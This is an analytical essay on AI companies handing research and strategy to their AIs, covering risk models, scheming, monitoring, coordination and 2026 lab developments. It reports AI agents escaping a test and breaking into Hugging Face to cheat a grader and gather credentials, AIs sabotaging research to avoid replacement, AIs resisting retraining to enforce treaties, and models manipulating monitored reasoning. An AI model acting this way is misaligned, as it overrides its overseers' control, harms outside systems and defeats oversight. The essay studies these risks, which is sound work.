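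This reply is hard to reconcile with the model's estimate of the work. At 20 times human speed, 25 years of work takes 15 months, which is five times the lead. If these AIs can finish the work in three months, it is at most five years' worth, and overseen AIs could do half of that. The post's author would answer that these AIs are much faster than 20 times human speed, and Greenblatt and Stastny would point out that the AIs can also gain more time after the handoff. But the three writers seem to have different amounts of work in mind, and the case for giving up oversight is weaker if there is less work to do.

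The minimum capability needed for a handoff may also be high, because some of the work afterward would require learning a new subject from very little information, as top human experts can. An AI that learned as efficiently, but from far more data than anyone sees in a lifetime, would probably be superhuman at most things. By the time a handoff was possible, the company would have no weak AI to hand over to. Greenblatt and Stastny tentatively think that AIs won't need to learn this well, because they can make up for it with more data and other advantages.

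Greenblatt and Larsen would go beyond the minimum in a few situations, according to the *distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap*. These include having a method that reliably prevents scheming in stronger AIs, or being able to control stronger AIs and get more safety research out of them. They doubt the second will happen, because even very clever AIs would still have to wait for people to understand their results.

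Bentham's Bulldog would wait for much stronger AIs and is not planning for an emergency. Without a deadline, people can test for as long as they like, so they have less need to settle for AIs that are barely good enough. But if larger models are more likely to scheme, people would still need stronger evidence that the AIs they waited for are safe.

### The delay trap

A company that waits too long to hand off can get into a spiral. Its AIs no longer have time to do the work, so it trains larger ones that might be faster. The training uses up more of its lead, so the new AIs have to be faster still.

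Suppose, with invented numbers, that the company has a six-month lead and 50 years of work to do. It spends two months training and one month testing, which leaves three months for the work. The AIs then have to work 200 times as fast as people, which they can do. But if the managers get nervous and test for another month, only two months remain, and the AIs have to work 300 times as fast.

The managers then decide to train a larger model, which takes a month. With one month left, the new model has to work 600 times as fast as people. If it is only 400 times as fast, it will miss the deadline too. It is also more likely to be scheming than the old one, and the company has no time to test it.

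The roadmap suggests that real companies may well make this mistake. Greenblatt and Larsen expect them to increase capabilities too quickly and then hand over to AI too late, out of a misplaced desire to stay involved.

The post's author concludes that once a company has AIs that are good enough, it shouldn't spend too much of its lead on testing. The roadmap, with its long pause, is more cautious about how much is too much, but both recommend stopping at the minimum capability, which avoids the spiral.

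A company already in the trap should demand safer AIs than it would have accepted earlier, even though it may feel that it has to hand over at once, because it has less to gain from a late handoff. If so little time remains that even honest AIs would cut the exogenous risk only from 40% to 35%, the highest loss-of-control risk it should accept drops from 32% to 7%.

### Better judgement without larger models

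The model also gives outside researchers a reason to help AIs with conceptual work. They could publish tests and training exercises that make AIs better at strategy or forecasting. If the company changes nothing else, its AIs then manage the rival better and the exogenous risk falls. Alternatively, the company can stop training sooner, because a smaller AI now has good enough judgement. That AI is worse at hiding its reasoning from people, and the company has more time to test it.

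Companies may neglect this work. Programming and machine learning have quick tests of success and earn money, but customers can't easily compare two AIs on a strategy that will take ten years to judge.

Some of the improvement would also make AIs better at scheming, since an AI that reasons well about strategy can reason about how to defeat a test. The post's author expects only a partial effect, because scheming also requires other abilities, such as thinking in ways that monitors can't read. At any given level of judgement, the AIs would be less dangerous than larger AIs that reached that level without the help.

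This benefit depends on the company responding as the model assumes. If it trains until a fixed date regardless of what its AIs can do, it ends up with an AI that is the same size as it would otherwise have been but better at scheming. If it never hands decisions to its AIs, human checking still limits progress, so giving the AIs better judgement adds danger and little benefit. The rival can also use published training exercises, which might shorten the company's lead.

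### Objections to the model

The post lists several ways the argument could fail. One is that the sum treats handing over to schemers after one month as no worse than handing over after six. In the five months between, a government might intervene, the companies might reach an agreement, or the rival's project might go wrong. An early takeover by the company's own AIs removes all these chances.

These chances can make a large difference. If the invented figures of 40% and 10% leave out such escapes, and there is a one-in-four chance that one of them ends the outside danger, the figures fall to 30% and 7.5%, and the limit on loss-of-control risk falls from 32% to about 25%.

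The model assumes reasonable managers who will give up some of their lead for safety, but a company may not be trying to minimise total risk. If its managers mainly want to win, they will train the largest models they can and may use the argument for an early handoff to justify skipping the tests. The author cynically predicts that companies will race as fast as possible.

The sum also leaves out the danger that a chief executive or a government will use the AIs to seize power illegally. Oversight offers little protection because the people planning the seizure may also run the oversight. Better judgement could increase the danger, since a coup also requires forecasting and strategy. Including this third risk might change which option looks best, but we can't tell how from the break-even figure.

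The risk of theft strengthens the case for stopping early. If a rival steals an AI that is very good at AI research and hacking, the company's lead could shrink a lot, so not building one is safer. Greenblatt and Stastny agree that weaker AIs do less damage when stolen, but they think any AI capable enough for a handoff would already be dangerous enough in the wrong hands to call for strong defences.

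The assumption that larger models are more likely to scheme may be false. Developers may cause much of the tendency by rewarding the wrong behaviour in training, through wrongly marked answers or badly designed exercises. If a larger model can learn from fewer examples, people could train it on a small set of good ones and check each result carefully. It might then be less inclined to scheme than a small model, though more capable of it. The author calls the effect of size an open question but guesses that the tendency grows with size. If it shrinks instead, the company has less reason to hand over to the weakest AIs that can do the job.

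A forum reference page, *Handoff*, lists other ways in which handoffs differ, such as which decisions the AIs take over and how easily people could reverse the arrangement. The model lets the level of oversight vary but includes neither of these factors. A company might let its AIs make all research decisions while people handle negotiations, but it couldn't use the two-risk sum to compare that arrangement with a full handoff.

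### Other kinds of AI

The company in the model has tested its AIs and found nothing seriously wrong. The post's author infers that the company must be in one of three situations from the AI 2040 roadmap. In *Easyland*, the AIs do what people want. In *Slopolis*, they aren't scheming but produce slop. In *Lurkville*, they are scheming and keeping quiet about it. The tests have ruled out *Schemeria*, where the company keeps catching its AIs scheming, and *Hackistan*, where the AIs openly cheat at their tasks.

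A reply to the post added two more possibilities. In *Goodhartburg*, an AI's goals match people's well enough in ordinary use, and the difference appears only when the AI pursues its goals very hard. In *Incoheristead*, the AI's goals are ultimately opposed to people's, but it hasn't noticed because it isn't coherent or reflective enough. Either kind of AI could pass an interview while answering honestly, because it isn't hiding anything.

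These cases would undermine the advice about better judgement. An AI that reflects more carefully on its goals is more likely to discover that they conflict with people's, and it may then start scheming. The commenter therefore wanted AIs to have as little conceptual ability as possible for their general level of capability, which is the opposite of the advice drawn from the model.

Another commenter found the original argument compelling but similarly worried that better reasoning would lead AIs to discover their own misalignment. The commenter also saw a possible benefit that the post had missed. If AIs advised everyone who consulted them to slow down and coordinate, that alone might help a lot.

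The post's author doesn't want anyone to rely on the model. The arrows in the diagram show only whether one quantity raises or lowers another, and deciding whether a particular company should hand over would also require formulas and measured values. The situation may never arise, because the leading company might not be reasonable or might have no chance of building aligned AIs. The author's best guess is still that Greenblatt and his co-writers are broadly right, but the post adds no rigour to their case. It suggests that people might do better to follow simple rules, such as being open about what they are doing and refusing to do anything they expect to directly cause a catastrophe.

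## What happens after a handoff: faster, slower or reversed

Events might slow down after a handoff, perhaps within a couple of weeks, according to a short 2026 LessWrong post about handoffs by companies, governments or all of humanity. Its author is unsure and allows that events might instead move far faster. A speedup seems the more obvious result when a company hands over to its AIs for lack of time, because it expects them to work quickly.

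### Why events might speed up

The most direct reason is that human checking was slowing the AIs down. By the estimates given earlier, they would work 10 to 50 times as fast without it, so a job that took three months under oversight would take two to nine days.

The AIs also take over the competition with rivals. To stay ahead, as the Redwood Research plan normally requires, they would train successors, build factories and design weapons. New weapons can leave other governments less time to respond, as faster missiles did. A rival that learns of the handoff has a new reason to hand over decisions too, because its human managers now have to keep up with AIs. If both sides do so, their AIs can respond to each other's moves without waiting for people to confer.

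Deadlines may also change how AIs behave. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) describes simulated nuclear crises played by AI models. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was restrained in open-ended games and won none of them. When it faced defeat by a deadline, it became willing to use strategic nuclear weapons and won 75% of the time. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 was patient in open-ended games but was vulnerable to nuclear gambles brought on by a deadline. Newer models have since replaced both, and nobody had prepared either for a handoff. Still, a lab that hands over decisions because it is about to lose a race puts its AIs in much the same position.

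### Why AIs might slow down

The LessWrong author argues that AIs aligned with human values would see that the pace of progress was likely to cause human extinction, and would want to slow it. They would stay at about human-level intelligence, permit only moderate industrial and technological growth, and avoid pushing society or themselves into unfamiliar conditions. They would aim only to end the emergency, prevent coups and protect people's ability to think things through. They would put off an industrial explosion or the settlement of space, partly because AIs that are trustworthy now might not be trustworthy in much stranger conditions.

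On this view, the AIs could think very fast while the dangerous things grew slowly. A hundred thousand copies might spend a month drafting a treaty and working out how to verify it, without training a successor. Greenblatt and Stastny's plan allows this, since their AIs may slow rivals down instead of outrunning them. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether AIs could get rivals to slow down.

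AIs might prefer a slower pace even if they cared nothing for people. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), law professor Peter Salib argues that an AI has the same reasons as people to fear a more capable successor. He means only that the AI would act as though it were afraid.

Suppose developers reward an AI for making paper clips, and it learns to value bending metal because that is how it earned the reward. It then trains a more capable successor with the same reward. The successor finds that casting clips is more efficient and learns to value casting. It makes more clips, but it competes with the first AI for metal. Copying the reward doesn't ensure that the successor shares the first AI's values, because what an AI learns to value can differ from what its developers rewarded. The first AI can't simply copy its learned goals either, because they are spread across billions of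 numbers that nobody knows how to read.

Salib thinks AIs will probably recognize this danger before they can improve themselves, and will be able to improve themselves before they can align a successor. He therefore predicts that progress will plateau for a time at about human level, at least if the AIs have any influence over it. *AIs should also refuse to work on capabilities research* makes the related argument that AIs which speed up progress are building their own replacements and helping a race that their company might lose.

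One weakness is that a single exception could be enough. A forum commenter imagined 100 AIs, of which 99 refuse to build a successor and one builds it, either because it doesn't care what the successor values or because it is wrong about what the successor will do. AIs might also improve themselves in small steps that each look safe, learning from each how to take the next, so there might be no obvious point at which to stop. And AIs that obey their company may have no say, since its leaders could order them to keep going.

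Polls of current models offer weak evidence about their preferences. In *Should we pause the development of AI?*, a poll by Opper, which sells AI services, all six models voted no. GPT-5.4 answered that a pause would be hard to enforce worldwide and would probably help less responsible developers. Opper's *AI Roundtable Poll* asked at what risk of catastrophe a worldwide freeze would be better than continuing. Of 47 votes, 25 were for a risk of 1–10% and 21 were for a lower risk. These results are compatible if the models favour a pause that everyone joins and oppose one that rivals would ignore. But a model's answer in a poll doesn't show what it would do if it were in charge.

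### Whether AIs could reach the agreements that people couldn't

The people who handed decisions to AI were frightened too, and they had not managed to slow down. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading labs asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown, as Beatrice Nolan reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). In Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), a Treasury official explained the administration's reluctance by saying, "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause". The LessWrong author thinks AIs might do better than people because they would be more skilled negotiators, could build better coordination technology, and might be easier to trust.

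How much trust the labs need depends on what each side wants. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares their position to a game in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. Salib suggests their position may instead be a stag hunt, in which each side would rather slow down if it expected the other to do the same.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that each side values a joint slowdown at 10, a race at 3, racing alone at 6 and slowing down alone at 0. If the chance that the other side slows down is *s*, then slowing down is better when

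10s > 6s + 3(1 − s)

which holds when *s* is above about 43%. AIs that were only moderately trustworthy could therefore make a deal possible. But if racing alone is worth 12, no amount of trust is enough, and the deal needs penalties for cheating or some way to make cheating impossible.

The post's suggestion that others might trust AIs because they can inspect their "source code" comes from a branch of game theory in which programs read one another before acting. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) traces the idea to Tennenholtz's 2004 work. In a simple version, each program cooperates only if the other's text is identical to its own. If both players submit this program, they cooperate, and neither can gain by submitting a different one.

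The method is fragile when programs must predict what unfamiliar code will do. In a 2013 tournament, the top finishers ignored their opponents' code. Researchers have since made progress on small examples. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) gives computer-checked proofs of what happens when any two of eight chosen programs meet.

A large AI model is much harder to inspect than any of these. One reader of the LessWrong post objected that developers train today's AIs instead of writing them line by line, and that the AIs can't interpret their own weights any more than people can read their own neurons. Salib similarly says in a footnote that an AI's exposed code helps only if the other AI can understand the relevant parts. The reader didn't think the objection was central to the post, but it removes much of the reason to trust AIs more than people.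 AIs might still be better negotiators.

AIs could get around part of the problem by writing short programs to act for them. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), language models submit strategies as Python programs that can read each other's code. A similar program could release computing power to a rival once the rival met an agreed condition. But it could not show that the AI's owner had no secret project elsewhere.

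A lab could also give its rival a copy of the negotiating AI to question thousands of times, which nobody can do with a diplomat. But the LessWrong author points out that an adversary that stole the AI's weights could simulate its decisions and find out how to exploit it.

Intelligence does not guarantee good faith either. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* cites work in which AI models that reasoned better were quicker to betray their partners in games played only once. States have more reason to keep their word because they deal with one another repeatedly, but one successful betrayal in a race to superintelligence might end those dealings for good.

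Kokotajlo suggests that AIs could also enforce promises between states that distrust each other. *Types of Handoff to AIs* gives the example of the United States and China agreeing to respect each other's sovereignty forever, to escape a race in robots, weapons of mass destruction and superhuman persuasion.

This role conflicts with Greenblatt and Stastny's wish for AIs that accept orders and correction. If an American president can order the AI to break the treaty, China has no more reason to trust the AI than to trust the president. To enforce the treaty, the AI would have to refuse the order and prevent the president from retraining it to comply. The two governments could perhaps train an enforcer together and limit its authority to the treaty. They would still need to know that neither had given it a secret loyalty, and that its successors would also uphold the treaty.

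Some of these benefits don't require a handoff. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends building AI tools for making deals and collective decisions before progress becomes extremely fast. People could use these tools and still make the decisions themselves. Better lie detectors might also make leaders easier to trust. *Lie detection is best when it's cheap to cooperate* (2026) argues that such detectors could make treaties more robust, but could also help authoritarian governments survive and purge disloyal people. If such tools are enough to get a treaty, the possibility of slowing down later is a weaker reason to hand over now.

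### Why misaligned AIs might hurry

Misaligned AIs would also have reason to worry about their successors. But the LessWrong author expects they would probably need to improve themselves much faster and further than aligned AIs would, because misaligned AIs would have to disempower humanity before anyone detected them. The longer they wait, the more chances people have to find evidence, as OpenBrain's researchers did in one ending of *AI 2027*.

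How fast AI advances after a handoff probably depends on whether the AIs in charge can align a successor with themselves. Salib expects AIs that can do this, and can also improve themselves, to improve as fast as possible. AIs that can't align a successor might hold back and work on the problem in secret. Salib adds that they might sabotage human research to stop people from building a more capable replacement. So if AI progress slows after a handoff, the AIs could be trying to avoid being replaced as well as to protect people.

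### Four ways the danger could end

Greenblatt and Larsen's AI 2040 roadmap sketches four ways the leading project's AIs might prevent anyone from building a misaligned superintelligence. Which of the four are available depends heavily on how much developers have to give up to keep AIs aligned.

If aligning powerful AIs takes few extra resources, the leader can give its method to everyone. Rivals would have little reason to refuse it, and the world would end up with many aligned AIs under different owners. The leader would then have less need to hurry, but competition for money and power could still keep the pace high. This is the easiest of the four outcomes to defend because it requires no coercion. But an AI that reliably does what its owner wants also helps owners who want to oppress people.

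If alignment still takes a lot of resources, the leader may try to outrace everyone, which would be the fastest outcome. Greenblatt and Larsen imagine very rapid progress in software, then in nanotechnology (engineering matter at the molecular scale). Rivals that skipped the alignment work might overtake the leader unless it took more risks. If the leader won, one company's AIs would have enormous power without any public mandate, and a government that expected this might attack before the race was over.

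Regulation could require every developer to use the safer methods. This would slow progress, but companies would no longer gain an advantage by skipping safety. The leading company might instead persuade a government to ban all its competitors, leaving it with a monopoly, which Greenblatt and Larsen call regulatory capture. The rules would be more legitimate if legislators understood them and could have refused them, but that might be hard to judge if AIs had drafted the rules and argued for them. National laws also don't bind foreign labs, so the AIs would still need a treaty or some other way to slow those labs down.

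The leader could also stop its rivals by sabotage, or by taking over the world itself. If this worked, it might slow AI development greatly, because the leader would have no one left to race against. If it failed or the victims found out, they would have reason to speed up, retaliate or go to war. This outcome has by far the weakest claim to legitimacy, and people outside the company might struggle to tell it from the AI takeover that the handoff was supposed to prevent.

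### Handing decisions back

The LessWrong author thinks AIs might return decisions to people (a *handback*) for several reasons. The AIs might conclude that the handoff was a mistake by human standards, perhaps because too few people had agreed to it or because the company had overestimated the outside danger. They might have finished their limited job. Or they might need to become more capable to finish it, but find that they could not make themselves trustworthy at that level.

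The author also imagines AIs that know they are misaligned and are honest enough to hand back control because of it. Others might notice bad values spreading from copy to copy and hand back control before they were affected. Scheming AIs would not hand back control, so people could not count on a handback when they needed it most.

If the AIs hand back control while a rival is still racing, people face the original problem with less lead time. Greenblatt and Stastny mention that the AIs could instead arrange a pause of several decades, giving people time to work on alignment and resume control. They think this would probably be harder to achieve than continuing to rely on AIs.

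Until then, the LessWrong author expects people to be busy. AIs might ask trusted experts for help with philosophy or forecasting, and ask everyone else what they value. The AIs would interview real people instead of simulating them, which is slower but relies on familiar methods. They would also have to avoid manipulating the answers. In one imagined conversation, an AI recommends an essay to someone about to make a choice. It can pick only from a fixed list of 10 million, which limits how precisely it can steer the reader.

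Because a handback is possible, the author advises people not to dismantle human decision-making institutions. A commenter replied that this is necessary but probably not enough, because an institution can still formally exist after its staff have lost the ability to take control again. Advising AIs and reviewing their proposals gives people practice in judging someone else's solution, but not in coming up with the options, choosing under pressure or carrying out the decision.

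The commenter argued that people can judge difficult work because they have done similar work themselves. AIs would take over the hardest decisions first, which are the ones that teach people most. Reviewers might still sound competent long after they could no longer do the work. If the AIs performed well, nothing would reveal the loss, and keeping people in practice would look like a waste of money.

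This seems right, and it could happen even with honest AIs and a government that fully intended to resume control. The commenter didn't say how to prevent it. To help prevent it, officials could make some real decisions from start to finish without AI, and only then compare their choices with what the AIs would have done. But they could do this mainly when there was no deadline, so they would get the least practice at the emergency decisions that the AIs had taken over.

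### Early signs

In the first few days, people would learn more from what the AIs were producing than from how busy they were, because AIs drafting a treaty and AIs designing a successor would both be busy.

| What to watch | If events are speeding up | If events are slowing down |
|---|---|---|
| New generations of AI | Arrive at shorter intervals | Arrive less often, or stop |
| Computing power | Goes mostly to training more capable AIs | Goes mostly to safety and verification |
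| Factories and weapons | Orders rise sharply | Orders grow at about the old rate |
| Dealings with rivals | The AIs hide their work | The AIs open talks and accept inspections |
| Human advice | Plans go ahead before people can reply | The AIs wait for replies and sometimes change their plans |

Misaligned AIs could falsify a company's internal reports, so outsiders would need evidence the AIs didn't control, such as electricity use, chip deliveries and rivals' accounts of the talks. Outsiders could see more if research data centres had to publish their activity, as they would under the US–China deal described in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. If the LessWrong author's estimate of a couple of weeks is right, signs of a slowdown should appear early. If, after two months, new generations are still arriving faster and no rival has heard from the AIs, the AIs are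 probably racing, whether by choice or on orders.

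## OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

By the autumn of 2026, AIs were doing a large share of the research at OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies said that people were still in charge, and neither had made the nearly complete handoff that Greenblatt and Stastny describe. But OpenAI's chief scientist had publicly made part of the case for such a handoff. In July, some of OpenAI's AIs had escaped from a test and broken into another firm's computers.

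### What a lead is worth

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures progress by *time horizon*, the length of task that an AI completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long a skilled person would take. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., November 2026) estimates that this horizon doubles about every 3.6 months on tasks that are mostly software. The best public models had reached about 27 hours.

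At that rate, a lead of *m* months multiplies the length of task by 2 to the power of *m*/3.6.

| Lead | Difference in task length | Rival's time horizon if the leader's is 27 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2 times | 22 hours |
| 3 months | 1.8 times | 15 hours |
| 6 months | 3.2 times | 8.5 hours |
| 12 months | 10 times | 2.7 hours |

A three-month lead gives only a small advantage in capability. If AIs with a 27-hour horizon can do something dangerous, AIs with a 15-hour horizon can probably already do much of it. The leader gets three months to prepare, but its AIs would not be far enough ahead to stop a determined rival.

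The table covers only work that is easy to check. The models did much worse when METR tested them on tasks that need judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A lab that hands its strategy over to AIs needs them to be good at this kind of work, so the public models of November 2026 were probably still below the minimum handoff capability, even though they could do most of a week's programming work.

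Nobody outside the labs can say exactly how long the leads are. The strongest models that anyone can download come from Chinese developers and trail the best American ones by some months. OpenAI wrote in August that many outside models, including open ones, would "soon" match the abilities its AIs had shown in July. The gap between OpenAI and Anthropic is harder to estimate because each has models it hasn't released. In September OpenAI revealed that an unreleased model, more powerful than the one it had released a few days earlier, had proved one of the most famous conjectures in mathematics.

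Public scores are too imprecise to show how far one lab is ahead of another. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single index. It gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, a score of 154, with an uncertainty range of about 151.5 to 158.4. If the best score rises by 15 points a year, an illustrative assumption, that range covers more than five months of progress. Some of the error probably affects all models alike, so the gap between two models may be more certain than this range suggests. Even so, a lab that thinks it is three months ahead could be level with its rival or six months ahead.

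### Whether the deadline is moving closer

A lab's lead also depends on how fast all the labs are moving. Between August and October 2026, a small METR team spent 11 weeks at Anthropic looking at internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the team estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. The team tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI, and saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration in the next year.

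If every lab's doubling time fell by half, to 1.8 months, a three-month lead would be worth what a six-month lead is worth now, but the leader's staff would have to understand twice as much change in the same time.

The estimate is shaky. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when models from other labs are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company wanted to withhold confidential details that might help competitors go faster. That may be a good reason, but it means that competition between labs keeps outsiders from checking how fast they are moving.

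Anthropic seems to have been unsure too. Its public risk report in August said that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and said the company might plausibly have passed two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but said those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

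Even if a rival's research speeds up, it is unclear how soon the rival could build a superintelligence. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) writes that the assessment was persuasive evidence that AIs would fully automate AI research sooner than expected, but only moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating until it produced superintelligence. A shortage of computing power for experiments might still slow progress. A rival might therefore automate its research and still be far from superintelligence, a possibility Reed raised.

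### The escape from OpenAI's tests

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack when some of them got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release was mainly responsible. The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

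| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an unauthorised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and on-call staff decide that the test can continue |
| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI opens a security investigation; it later resumes the tests |
| 11–12 July | The agents break into Hugging Face |
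| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in |
| 19 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to discover what its agents are doing |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects them to the break-in |
| 21 July | OpenAI admits publicly that its models were responsible |

Hugging Face was the first to disclose the attack publicly. It could tell that an autonomous AI system was responsible but not which model the system was using, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI noticed eight days after the break-in and about seven weeks after the first warning signs.

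The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that they also got into four other services that OpenAI did not name. Inside OpenAI, they read 956 stored secrets and gained administrator access to a research cluster. OpenAI says its customers' data was not affected. Anthropic and Meta later said their models had also hacked real systems during testing.

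According to OpenAI, the agents were trying to cheat on a very hard test by breaking into other people's computers to find the answers. Most of them already had an answer that would have passed, but they wrongly believed the grader would demand more. Some agents drifted further from the task and began collecting passwords and access that might be useful to the group.

The AI was rogue in the sense used so far, but far from superintelligent. The incident was a loss of control for OpenAI and an outside danger for Hugging Face. A lab that tightens control over its own AIs therefore reduces everyone else's exogenous risk, while a lab that removes oversight to protect itself from a rival may become the danger its rival fears.

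Some agents refused to take part, and one called the hacking "clearly unethical". Another paused, objecting that it should not harm real systems, but carried on after a fellow agent posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline. Nothing outside the test required anyone to finish in six minutes. One case can't show how often this would happen, but a lab that hands decisions to AI because time is short would put its AIs under similar pressure.

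### Whether people were too slow

Most of the delay in July had little to do with how fast people think, so the dates don't prove that people can't keep up with AIs. The agents could do a great deal in eight days, and the staff on call had misjudged an alert three weeks before. But OpenAI had already built AI monitors that read a model's written reasoning, and it was using them on many of its training runs, though not on these tests. Later checks showed that its current system would have caught the behaviour and paged the security team more than a day before the break-in.

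Monitoring of this kind also takes fairly little computing power. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts it at roughly 20% of the computing power used to run the monitored models. That is a much smaller burden than in the handoff model described earlier, where oversight slows the AIs at least tenfold.

The two figures are for different kinds of oversight. A monitor looks for theft, unauthorised access and other recognisable misbehaviour. In the handoff model, people also have to understand the AIs' research well enough to spot a subtle mistake or a hidden plan, and OpenAI's 20% includes none of that work. Still, after the events of July, a lab has good reason to use all the low-overhead oversight it has before concluding that oversight is too slow.

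In *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), an essay OpenAI published in September, the company's chief scientist writes that OpenAI is becoming less able to rely on monitoring models' written reasoning. Newer models can do more without writing down their reasoning, and they are getting better at manipulating what they do write.

OpenAI plans to rely more on AI for protection. When the new monitoring system raises its most serious alert, staff must pause the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Eventually the company wants the system to shut down dangerous work by itself. OpenAI also expects AI models to do most security work soon, "including defending against other models", because protection has to work as fast as the agents do.

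This is the argument from lack of time on a smaller scale, but an automatic shutdown is one of the safer decisions to hand over. If the system stops a training run by mistake, the company loses some hours of computing, whereas the automatic nuclear systems considered earlier would have taken an irreversible action. Putting AIs in charge of all of a lab's security is a much larger trust handoff, since a scheming AI in that position could let other schemers out and tell the staff that all was well. Agent-4 had this job in *AI 2027*.

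### The pause

OpenAI also slowed down. It stopped one kind of training for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and put its largest planned run on hold while it tested smaller ones. It described the costs as substantial. At METR's rate of doubling, two weeks without any progress would leave a lab's time horizon about 9% shorter than it would otherwise have been. OpenAI paused only some of its training, so its loss was probably smaller, although holding back the largest run could add to it.

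OpenAI gave up 9% after the Hugging Face breach, without an agreement and without knowing whether Anthropic would slow down too. A lab that can do this has more time than the argument for handing decisions to AI usually assumes. eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that safety matters more than "any company's momentum".

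OpenAI's figures also show how easily a partial pause can shift computing to other models instead of reducing it. On 7 August, OpenAI found early evidence that Astra, its next major model, might have critical hacking abilities, and restricted work on it. Over the next week, the hardware in use for training experiments on Astra-class models fell by 59%. Other models took up about 85% of the freed hardware, so the total in use barely changed. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks after the restrictions began.

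### Agents that belong to nobody

Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, describes a more lasting version of the July danger in a personal essay. According to Axios's summary, "self-sovereign" agents could earn money, buy their own computing power and spread across networks. Ball compares them to "autonomous digital corporations, or even societies", and thinks a real loss of control is entirely possible unless people act.

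OpenAI could stop its July agents because they were running on its machines. Agents that paid for their own servers in several countries would be harder to stop. This makes the outside danger more serious, but also less like a deadline. Such agents could appear gradually, from many developers, and people could fight them with better security and checks on who rents computing power. Ball proposes a modest step, a formal policy for publicly reporting serious AI incidents. None of these measures would obviously work better if a lab stopped overseeing its own AIs.

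Pachocki comes closer to the argument for handing decisions to AI. *An Alien Mind* calls defence against other AI the strongest reason to keep training much smarter models quickly. It argues that people will need aligned AIs to secure infrastructure, invent new protections and stop rogue agents "in real time", which no human security team could do alone. These claims cover the first three steps of the argument: a danger from outside, people who are too slow to respond, and AIs that could cope.

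But Pachocki rejects the last step, writing that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer, and that the need for defences must not become "an excuse for recklessness". In the terms used earlier, Pachocki thinks *q*, the risk if people keep control, is high and growing, but isn't willing to assume that *p*, the chance that the AIs are scheming, is low. Pachocki proposes automating research while keeping people involved, and slowing down when safety falls behind.

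A lab might find it hard to do both. Smarter models are more useful for defense, but they are also a threat to others if their developers can't align them. The July escape happened while OpenAI was measuring how dangerous its models were, which is one of the more defensive reasons for running them.

### Research and strategy

In September 2026 Anthropic estimated that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. It based the estimate on ratings from its own models, which may share the blind spots of the model they rate. The figure also depends heavily on what counts as leading, a word Campbell (2026) put in quotation marks in the title *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. An AI that picks an experiment, runs it and writes up the result might count as leading even if a researcher chose the problem.

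Anthropic says that people supervised the work, which could mean that somebody read each result closely or only looked at the final summary. Other figures suggest that people have less time for each piece of work than they used to. Tom's Hardware reported that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that went into Anthropic's products and internal systems, and that a typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025. If engineers spent the same number of hours on review as before, each line would get an eighth of the attention. AI reviewers can do some of the checking, but the company is then relying on AI to catch mistakes in AI-written code.

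The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review had already become the bottleneck. This creates pressure to hand decisions to AI. The company can hire more reviewers, accept the delay or check less.

OpenAI said it had reached its milestone of an "automated research intern" in September, as planned. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) defines this as a system that can do clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Until June, agents had worked fewer hours in total than the staff. The median researcher by agent use used more than $600 worth of AI a day at public prices.

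Running time does not measure useful output, and the agents still needed a lot of help. More than half of their successes on tasks of four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. The company says people set research priorities, choose which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale, pause or release a system.

OpenAI sorted the agents' output into six kinds of research work, from deciding what to work on to reporting the results. High-level planning made up a minimal share. This is some evidence that the company has delegated research and kept strategy, but the measure counts words, and an AI's one-page memo on which project to cancel could matter more than a million words of its code.

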